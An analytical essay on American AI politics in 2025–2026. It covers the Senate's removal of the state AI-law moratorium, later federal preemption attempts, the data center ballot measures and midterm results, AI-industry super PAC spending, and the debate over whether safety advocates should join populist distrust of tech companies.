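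The lopsided vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, described it as an effort by Republican leaders to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. He said, as quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, that they wanted a unanimous vote so that nobody could read it as the real count, and that opponents had won "a really close" fight. Chilson's institute favored federal preemption, so he had a reason to play down the defeat. But his explanation would account for Cruz's vote against his own proposal, and on Monday a reporter still counted only three likely Republican defections.

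### Which opponents moved votes

Blackburn's reversal is the best clue, but observers explain it differently. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the letter from 130 organizations appears to have sparked it. Woolf emphasizes the anger of Bannon and his allies. AP gives most of the credit to conservatives, including governors and the Heritage Foundation, who had been eroding Republican support for weeks. It quotes Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, as saying that hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

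These explanations fit together reasonably well. The lawyers gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and the populists made leaving it politically safer. All of this happened within about 24 hours, so nobody can measure the two effects separately. Unions and progressive groups probably moved fewer votes, because the senators most likely to listen to them already opposed the moratorium.

Davis reported these figures himself, and they are modest. If his 3,000 callers had spread their contacts evenly, each senator would have received about 90. Republican senators presumably received more than Democrats, though, and may have thought the callers represented many other voters.

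Leicht, who opposes building a popular AI safety movement, thinks the campaign worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine and spontaneous, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. He thinks that if safety donors had spent the previous year organizing populist conservatives, those supporters could have dismissed the calls as a paid campaign. He adds that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

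Transformer gives organized groups more credit, arguing that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others. This does not really contradict Leicht, because LawAI supplied an argument that other people could check and repeat, without claiming to speak for a large group. The Daily Signal's use of LawAI's work shows that conservatives were willing to do so. Safety organizations seem to have been most useful as experts for a campaign whose public support came from elsewhere.

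Still, Transformer calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that spared laws protecting children and performers. Transformer argues that a moratorium aimed only at laws on extreme risks, like the vetoed California bill SB 1047, would probably have passed. That is a guess, but Blackburn's compromise makes it plausible.

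The victory also left the leaders of both commerce committees frustrated with Blackburn, according to IAPP, which predicted that KOSA would be much less likely to advance.

### The attempts that followed

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought to add it to the annual defense bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). Much the same coalition opposed the attempt, which failed. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the opponents, along with California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

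| When | Method | Effect on state AI laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year halt to enforcement, later five | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Defense bill | Ban on state AI regulation | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits against state laws, and loss of some broadband money | Partly carried out |
| March 2026 | White House framework for Congress | States could not regulate AI development | No law |
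| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| November 2026 | Rewritten FRONTIER Act | Only weaker state laws would give way | Sponsor has released a summary |

Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of their broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law this way, and National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found several parts of the plan stalled the following spring. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FTC asked in July for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, including Colorado's.

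The administration could influence state AI laws without winning in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though Colorado's governor could also have had other reasons to sign a milder law.

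A White House letter was enough to stop an AI bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Those with popular chatbots that children could reach would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still won a Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

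Later federal proposals tried to separate the coalition's members. The White House framework of March 2026 would have let states keep general laws protecting children and consumers, and let local governments decide where data centers go. But the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The framework would have protected many of the laws Blackburn had worried about losing, while endangering those safety advocates had won in California and New York. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Blackburn, who had introduced her own AI bill, called the framework a roadmap.

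The Great American AI Act offered safety advocates something as well. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says large frontier developers would have needed an independent audit every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could have cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. In return, states would have lost, for three years, their power to regulate how companies develop AI.

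### Whether the coalition agrees on any rule

Much of the 2025 coalition rejected that trade. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen quickly objected to the preemption. In addition, 203 state lawmakers wrote against the freeze. This opposition is some evidence against Transformer's guess that a moratorium limited to frontier safety laws would have passed easily, but it is not a direct test, because the 2026 bill needed 60 Senate votes and the 2025 provision did not.

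People who fear catastrophe had more reason to consider a deal. Leicht argued in 2025 that safety advocates and the technology industry's allies in the administration should trade preemption for frontier safety rules. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose priority is catastrophic risk, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A union or a child-safety group may not think audits of frontier models make up for weaker state powers.

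Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, anticipated this problem after the 2025 vote. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*. Opponents of the moratorium could each vote no for a different reason, but supporters of a new law have to agree on one text.

The best example of a positive proposal from this alliance is Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on government testing of advanced AI. It combines a populist conservative's distrust of the companies with a rule that safety advocates want. Leicht doubts that it means much, because senators can easily get attention by proposing bills that are unlikely to pass, and their incentives would change if they had to govern. The bill hasn't passed in more than a year, which is consistent with his view, but bills with serious sponsors can take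 much longer, as KOSA has.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies made a similar demand in May 2026, asking the president to test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. Such a rule would be stricter than any frontier-model law that an American state has adopted. One of the leading signers, Brendan Steinhauser, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety organization, so the two movements were working together on a specific request as well as opposing a common enemy. Leicht thinks opponents could use connections like this to discredit populist support.

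The administration had been considering government clearance for some frontier models. But within days of the letter, Trump pulled out of signing an executive order on AI. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes his reversal to technology billionaires. In 2025, Bannon's side had needed only to keep a few Republican senators from siding with the industry. This time it needed the president to act, so the industry could win by persuading him not to.

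Trahan is now trying to write a bill that more of the coalition could support. Her November 19 summary adopts floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also plans audits and disclosure for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said in December that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

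Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with 56 Senate seats they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Opponents of the moratorium needed the same number in 2025. Democrats would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

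## Data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, after many of their candidates campaigned against data centers. On the same day, local voters voted against data center development in 40 of 41 ballot contests. The local results clearly show opposition in those places, but it is much harder to tell how many Americans chose a member of Congress because of AI.

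### Why data centers became the target

A data center needs land, power and usually a permit, so its neighbors can object before it is built, whereas the public has no vote on whether a company trains a new model.

Electricity bills are a large part of the complaint. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that data centers' demand for power is driving up energy costs across Ohio, and that residents feared what they would have to cut next. In a poll of 1,500 likely voters by the Republican firm Cygnal (2026), 53 percent said a grid fee of $5 to $10 would strain them. But 38 percent blamed utilities first for rising bills, so not all of the anger is directed at technology companies.

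People also oppose data centers for reasons other than distrust of AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. When asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental damage such as heavy water use, 15 percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

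Distrust probably matters more than that last figure suggests, because people don't always name the attitudes behind their objections. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. At a Newsweek webinar after the election, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described focus groups about data centers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Some participants apparently wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Others, told that data centers run services such as Netflix, replied that those already worked fine.

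Secrecy makes the distrust worse. *Why US voter anger at Big Tech is only just beginning* (2026), an opinion article in The National, describes developers using non-disclosure agreements that made it almost impossible for residents to learn about projects in advance. Some developers then insulted opponents. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who proposed a 40,000-acre data center in Utah, blamed the opposition on the Chinese government. Community groups sued him for defamation, and Fox News apologized for airing his claims. The dispute had shifted from water and land to a businessman's behavior, which is closer to the kind of scandal that Culpepper and Lee describe.

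In Cygnal's polling, 86 percent of voters supported laws that would make AI data centers pay for their own expansion of the grid. Only 25 percent were confident that companies would keep the promises in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment on electricity costs. This fits the theory that distrust creates demand for regulation, since many voters wanted a law to enforce what companies had already promised to do.

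Opponents of data centers can also win quickly through ballot measures. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a grassroots group collected 1,000 signatures to put a measure on the April 2026 ballot requiring voter approval for tax financing districts above $10 million, which cities also use for data centers. It was the first measure of its kind and won 66 percent of the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Voters in Monterey Park, California, went further and banned data centers permanently, with more than 86 percent in favor, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. A campaigner told Governing that future city councils could not overturn the ban, even if developers paid to elect friendlier members. The developer had already withdrawn in March.

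Bereaved parents have campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act for years without getting it through Congress. They need both chambers and the president to agree, while opponents of a data center often need only a local council or a majority of local voters.

### The local votes of November 3

The best count of the local contests comes from the elections site Ballotpedia. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them:

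- five full bans
- twelve partial bans, including bans on large facilities only
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two zoning measures
- two requirements for voters to approve certain projects
- two advisory votes against data centers
- one requirement that developers seeking tax breaks give the community financial guarantees

Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have favored data centers. Seven were advisory, and four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, so that companies could build there. The one exception to the pattern was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure requiring public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

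In Ohio, 76 percent of voters in Urbana and 77 percent in Hubbard supported data center bans, and 87 percent in Perry supported proposed restrictions. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and allowed only another public vote to reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

These contests are not a random sample of the country. Twenty-one of the 41 were in Ohio, which *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) gives as a reason for caution. Many took place because opponents had organized or a company had proposed a particular project. But this selection can't explain the whole result, because the exit polls also found large national majorities against having a data center nearby. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*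 (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

The votes will have less legal effect than their margins suggest. Nine of the 40 results came from nonbinding advisory votes. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many other measures apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or for a limited time. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The article also points out that existing data centers will face less new competition and may charge higher rents, so the votes could benefit some of the companies that voters were angry at.

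Communities that reject data centers may also lose money and jobs. A study from the research foundation of Ohio's chamber of commerce put past and planned data center investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030, and also counted jobs and tax revenue. The chamber represents businesses that would benefit, but voters apparently saw some truth in the claim. In earlier CBS News polling, more people thought data centers would help local tax revenue than thought they would hurt it. Voters who reject a data center anyway accept losing those benefits, which makes their opposition more convincing than agreement with a pollster that AI needs regulation.

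### The races for Congress and governor

Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They also gained more than two dozen House seats. AI was prominent in several of these races.

Sherrod Brown won in Ohio after calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) explains that the attack was about Husted's role in attracting projects and securing tax breaks for them. Brown needed to convince voters that Husted had served technology companies at their expense, but not that AI was dangerous.

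In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted data centers before ordering a pause on permits. Curi (2026) reports in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* that Hinojosa wants a stricter policy, a moratorium that stays in place until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new American data center capacity expected in 2028. Including other states where Democrats won, nearly two-thirds of the national total could face delays, although most analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

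The 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws also returned as a campaign issue. Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts attacking Republicans who had voted for the moratorium, and Democratic candidates beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Members who voted for the moratorium had little reason to expect trouble at the time, but opponents used the vote against them almost a year and a half later.

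Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements portraying Republicans as too accommodating to AI companies, according to a column by Dan Walters in The Signal. As late as September, Winsor (2026) complained in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that the party was doing little with public anger at technology companies, with the partial exception of data centers. Candidates seem to have found data centers easier to campaign on than a general program for AI.

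### How AI could be a major factor for 56 percent and the main one for 1 percent

An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Yet Buchanan said of Cygnal's post-election poll that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Both figures are plausible because the polls measured different things.

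| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% called them a "crucial or major factor" |
| CBS News exit poll | How much AI data centers mattered | A major factor for over half, but not the most crucial issue |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% for AI, last among the options |
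| AP Voter Poll | The top issue facing the country | Most named the economy or the state of democracy |

Voters who are angry about data centers may not name them as their main issue. Suppose a woman in Ohio is furious about her electric bill, blames a new data center for it and votes for Brown. She will probably call data centers a major factor if a pollster asks how much they mattered, but she may well choose the cost of living if asked what drove her vote. Someone who thinks technology billionaires have bought the government might choose corruption. In Navigator Research's May 2026 survey of 1,500 people, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), AI also got 1 percent in a list of issues, compared with 16 percent for inflation and 15 percent for government corruption.

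The NBC figure shows how widespread the concern was, while the Cygnal figure shows how few people ranked it above everything else. NBC's probably overstates AI's importance, since voters could call any number of issues major. Cygnal's probably understates it, because listing AI as its own issue separates it from the bills and political favors that made people angry about it. The similar CBS result may not independently confirm NBC's, because American television networks have often shared exit-poll interviews.

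Neither poll shows how many people would have voted differently if data centers had not been an issue. A lifelong Democrat could consider AI a major factor and still have voted for the same candidate without it. But a small group can decide a close race. If 1 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two percentage points.

When Cygnal asked respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. AI seems to have become an active concern by November, but most people did not consider it the most important issue.

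### A vote against Trump or against technology?

The tech industry attributes the midterm results to voters' anger with the president. "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate," said Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, a trade group formed with backing from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. Landymore (2026) quotes him and rejects his argument in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, but much of the evidence supports Kovacevich.

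Republicans were trailing in the polls before the campaign against data centers peaked. In May, Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) showed Democrats ahead by six points and found that every basic measure of the national mood had moved against the president's party. By August the lead was seven points, according to Cygnal's *Poll* (2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42 percent of registered voters considered their vote a vote against Trump, while 22 percent considered it a vote for him.

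In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him in an analysis of its exit polls, and pointed to the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran. Democrats would almost certainly have gained seats even without any proposed data centers.

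Kovacevich also said that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data center bans won at a higher rate than those who supported them. But the candidates who supported bans may have had harder races, since a Democrat in a safe state has less need for a popular attack on the incumbent party than one in Texas or Ohio. A fair comparison would match candidates in similar states.

California offers better support for his view. On election night, a proposed 5 percent tax on people with more than $1 billion in assets, including the technology industry's richest people, seemed headed for defeat. Opponents had a lot of money and the support of prominent Democrats, including Governor Newsom, but the tax was an obvious way for voters to punish technology billionaires if that was all they wanted.

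The best statistical case that data centers helped Democrats comes from research published by Talking Points Memo. Forty-eight percent of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate, compared with 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether opposition to data centers moved people toward Democrats or dislike of Trump turned people against data centers. Trump had loudly promoted construction, at one point saying that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center.

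CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican voters differed little in the places that restricted data centers. Distrust shared by voters in both parties makes a ballot measure easier to win, but it doesn't automatically help either party.

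AI probably helped Democrats somewhat as an issue, especially in races where candidates made data centers central, but nobody has reliably measured how much. Politicians may still act on the belief that it helped, and that belief may matter more for passing laws than the number of votes the issue moved. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, as saying that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to. Senator Hawley endorsed a nationwide data center moratorium the day after the election, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (The Week, 2026).

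### The two networks of AI money

Companies and investors on both sides of the fight over AI rules spent heavily through *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI in place of state laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded its rival, Public First. That group supports transparency requirements for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it wants state laws to remain in force.

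Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its largest donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. Anthropic reportedly gave $20 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million. These figures come from HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarizes reporting by The Intercept and others.

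The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in that primary, and Leading the Future had named him as its first target. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, 39.1 percent to 35 percent with most votes counted.

Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, while Public First's spent about $13.2 million for him, so industry spending alone does not explain his defeat. Lasher had the support of Governor Hochul, the retiring congressman and a separate super PAC that spent $10 million. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. His defeat shows that a safety advocate can lose even when more AI money is spent for him than against him, but it does not show that voters rejected his law.

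Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Only 31 percent of Leading the Future's total, or about $2.3 million, went to competitive races, though it had $34 million available. According to The Intercept, the industry retreated because it discovered how much the public disliked data centers. That is plausible for Leading the Future, since visible support from an unpopular industry does little for a candidate, but it does not explain why Public First, whose cause was more popular, also spent little. Both may have preferred primaries because fewer people vote in them, so the same money can have more influence.

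The industry's late efforts did not go well. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The Leading the Future and Public First networks both still had successes, partly because they had backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. A Public First group spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee against a progressive challenger in her March primary in North Carolina, which she won easily.

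### When an AI company pays for stricter rules

With Anthropic's money involved, this contest set one part of the industry against another, as HR NEWS puts it, rather than the industry against the public. HR NEWS also notes that Anthropic was preparing for a record stock-market debut. Both sides could describe their positions as matters of principle, and both had a lot of money at stake.

Some of Public First's goals fit Anthropic's interests. Large developers already publish safety plans, so a law requiring these plans would add little work for them and would force less careful rivals to publish plans too. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors. Defending state laws is harder to explain this way, because those laws bind Anthropic too and could become stricter. A company can want a rule because it is good for business and also because its leaders fear what their industry is building.

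The condition on Anthropic's $20 million gift keeps the company's money out of campaigns only in a limited sense, because a nonprofit that receives money for other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections. Even if it doesn't, a group that depends on one company may hesitate to ask for rules that would seriously hurt that company. The best evidence would be Public First campaigning for a binding rule that Anthropic opposed, since supporting measures Anthropic already accepts wouldn't prove independence.

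The funding is a political problem as well as an ethical one, because opponents of a safety bill can tell voters who distrust every AI company that one laboratory is paying for rules to use against its rivals. That charge could persuade them even if the bill is good. Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, said at the same event as Persily that AI companies want to say they accept regulation while keeping it light, and that they will work with both parties to achieve this.

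Refusing the money would also have drawbacks. Leading the Future had more than $100 million before most voters had heard of it, and people worried about catastrophe rarely have that much unless they work in the industry. The data center campaigns offer a partial alternative. In Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and ordinary residents helped more than a dozen communities draft ballot measures. But these campaigns asked people to protect their own towns, and residents may be less willing to volunteer for a bill on testing AI models.

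### What the winners have proposed

The election gave Democrats more power over AI but no agreed program. Franzen describes it as a historic result with "no single Democratic AI mandate". In July, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center. The proposals and promises made around the election address four different concerns.

| Concern | Proposal or promise | How far it has gone |
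|---|---|---|
| Local costs | Hinojosa's moratorium until Texas passes new protections | A campaign promise until she takes office |
| Local costs | Conserve Ohio's constitutional ban on large data centers | Collecting signatures |
| Jobs | House progressives' promise to protect workers from "AI billionaires" | No detailed plan |
| Consumer protection | Investigations of AI pricing and stronger protections for children online | Letters to companies and campaign promises |
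| Catastrophic risk | Newsom's call for AI oversight, which could also cover other harms | A report and an offer of a special session |

The most specific ideas concern local costs. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues name winners of the governor's races in Ohio, Georgia, Wisconsin and Michigan who have supported some form of data center moratorium. These officials can act on permits and electricity prices without waiting for Congress.

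The clearest gap in policy is on jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would ruin careers they were just starting. Asked at the Newsweek webinar how policymakers could respond, he said he did not think there was yet "a robust policy response". He mentioned training and rules on layoffs, but it is hard to prove that a company laid someone off because of AI.

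Democrats have more experience with consumer protection and a clear method for pursuing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and several House members wrote to the head of McDonald's about its alleged use of AI to set different prices in different locations. Bharat Ramamurti, a former Biden adviser, expects investigations into the ways AI affects everyday life. These subjects interest voters, who can easily follow hearings about them, but lawmakers won't learn from an inquiry into restaurant prices whether an AI laboratory can control its most capable model.

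Congress has more members concerned about catastrophic AI risk than before. Curi names Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota among the safety advocates who won or were about to win seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier-model bills, was leading his House race on election night. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology leaders for building bunkers while they warn that their own creation "risks human extinction". In that line he expressed both distrust of the companies and fear of the technology, but he did not propose a policy.

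The most concrete safety ideas came from people outside government. Penniman wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Persily favors incident reporting and testing before release, and thinks liability law cannot adequately address existential risk.

Newsom's move could matter sooner. In November he issued a long report calling for stronger AI oversight and accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". He later said he was willing to call a special legislative session to pass AI guardrails. Walters sees this as a change for a governor who had been close to the technology industry and reluctant to regulate AI strictly, and as preparation for a probable presidential campaign.

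The offer will not last long, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes over in January. He will inherit a budget that depends heavily on the AI boom. California's income tax revenue has been well above projections, partly because stock prices have risen and employees have sold shares in companies such as Anthropic. The legislature's budget analyst warned that a bust would cause severe shortfalls and almost certainly force the state to cut spending or raise revenue within a couple of years.

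## Can distrust be directed toward safety rules?

The Democrats who won in 2026 have no agreed program on AI, so people with a finished proposal have an unusually good chance of getting politicians to adopt it. Some safety advocates think they should join the much larger public that distrusts AI companies and offer it their proposals. This could work for some safety measures, particularly outside audits and incident reporting, but it depends on the new allies continuing to insist on those measures when someone offers them something they want more.

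### The argument for an alliance

1. Most of the public already distrusts AI companies.
2. Safety advocates have expertise and some money, but few voters.
3. Both groups want the government to constrain the companies.
4. When public anger peaks, people who have a proposal ready can shape the law.
5. Safety advocates should therefore join the backlash and supply the text.

Alex McCoy of Humans First argues in Transformer that lost jobs, surveillance, data centers and harm to children are "symptoms" of a single problem, which is that billionaire investors and executives answer to nobody. He thinks people who fear extinction are looking at the same problem from another angle. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination", meaning they should approach parents and the neighbors of data centers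 about their own concerns. Akshyae Singh runs an eight-week program that helps online content creators explain AI risk to ordinary audiences. A report by Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer, found most safety advocacy "disconnected from broader public energy".

The claim that the public distrusts technology companies is the best-supported part of the argument. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, cited in the blog post *Artificial Debates*, 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10 percent had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. But the public may distrust safety advocates too. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, observed that the safety community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and recruits students. Outsiders can't easily tell this apart from an ordinary pursuit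 of power. He suggested putting more effort into informing the public, which looks less like a bid for control. Safety advocates who write laws and rely on other people's anger to pass them could look very much like they are seeking control.

It is also broadly true that safety advocates lack voters. A 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, cited by Transformer, found that every demographic group ranked extinction at the bottom of its AI concerns. But a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction in October 2026, so advocates mainly lack people who would vote or campaign on the issue.

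The successful privacy laws in Europe and California both began as drafts that predated the scandal, which supports the claim about having a proposal ready. But supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act also had a draft ready and still couldn't get it through Congress in almost five years. Safety advocates also have to expect other groups to bring their own drafts.

### AI populism

The technology writer Jasmine Sun uses the term *AI populism* for the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". Sun (2026) writes in *AI populism's warning shots* that people who hold this view believe out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public in order to lay off workers and watch everyone else. They care little whether a chatbot is useful or a driverless taxi is safer than a human driver.

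Sun visited Washington in late March 2026 and found labor unions, environmentalists and social conservatives hurrying to prepare plans for AI. Nobody knows how far or how fast AI will develop, so it is a convenient reason for policies people already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders sees it as a reason for government health insurance or a tax on billionaires, and the Pentagon sees it as a reason to control private companies more tightly. "Because AI", Sun writes, has become the new "because China". A bill on testing frontier models would have to compete with these plans for support from the same angry public, and many of the plans' supporters have been organizing for decades.

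Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, doubts that AI populism is distinct from populism in general. In remarks quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he says people see AI as an extension of a system that was already unfair, so their anger is "just 'populism'". The distinction matters for an alliance with safety advocates. People who object to AI itself might accept almost any rule that restrains it, but people whose real complaint is inequality have little reason to fight for an audit of a frontier model, because it does nothing to reduce inequality.

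An alliance can hide such differences by using vague words. The forum post *Conflationary Alliances* describes large alliances of people who support the same word but mean different things by it, and suggests that "safety" may be one of these words. To a parent it may mean that a chatbot won't encourage self-harm, to a union that a machine won't injure or replace workers, and to a safety advocate that people keep control of a very capable system. All of them could campaign for an "AI safety act". They would discover the disagreement when someone had to write the act, and opponents could then divide them by offering one group what it wants and leaving the others out.

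Organizers have already met a mild form of this problem. PauseAI's British branch planned a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mostly with AI's current harms. PauseAI organizer Joseph Miller wrote that nearly everyone he knew in AI safety favored broad coalition protests in theory, but had misgivings once they had to work with people who don't emphasize extinction. Miller found Pull the Plug's organizers sincere and good to work with. However, groups need to agree on much more to back a bill together than to hold a joint protest.

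### Leicht's objections to a popular movement

Leicht made the fullest case against building a popular safety movement. He wrote in 2025, before most of the events that now make such a movement look attractive. He gives five reasons for thinking that safety advocates would do more harm than good by trying to build one.

One problem is that good safety policy keeps changing, while a movement needs a fixed demand. A movement formed around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Members often see a change of goal as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one demand, and Leicht notes that nobody managed to transfer their support to another cause afterward. Modest demands such as transparency are easier to revise, but he doubts they would excite anyone.

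Advocates could respond by demanding an institution that tests models, instead of a specific number. "Nobody should release a powerful model until an outsider has tested it" is simple and would still make sense when the tests change. Steve Bannon and other Trump allies asked for something close to this in May 2026, so it can evidently appeal beyond specialists. A large movement would still struggle to tell a rigorous test from a weak one, and would have to trust experts to judge.

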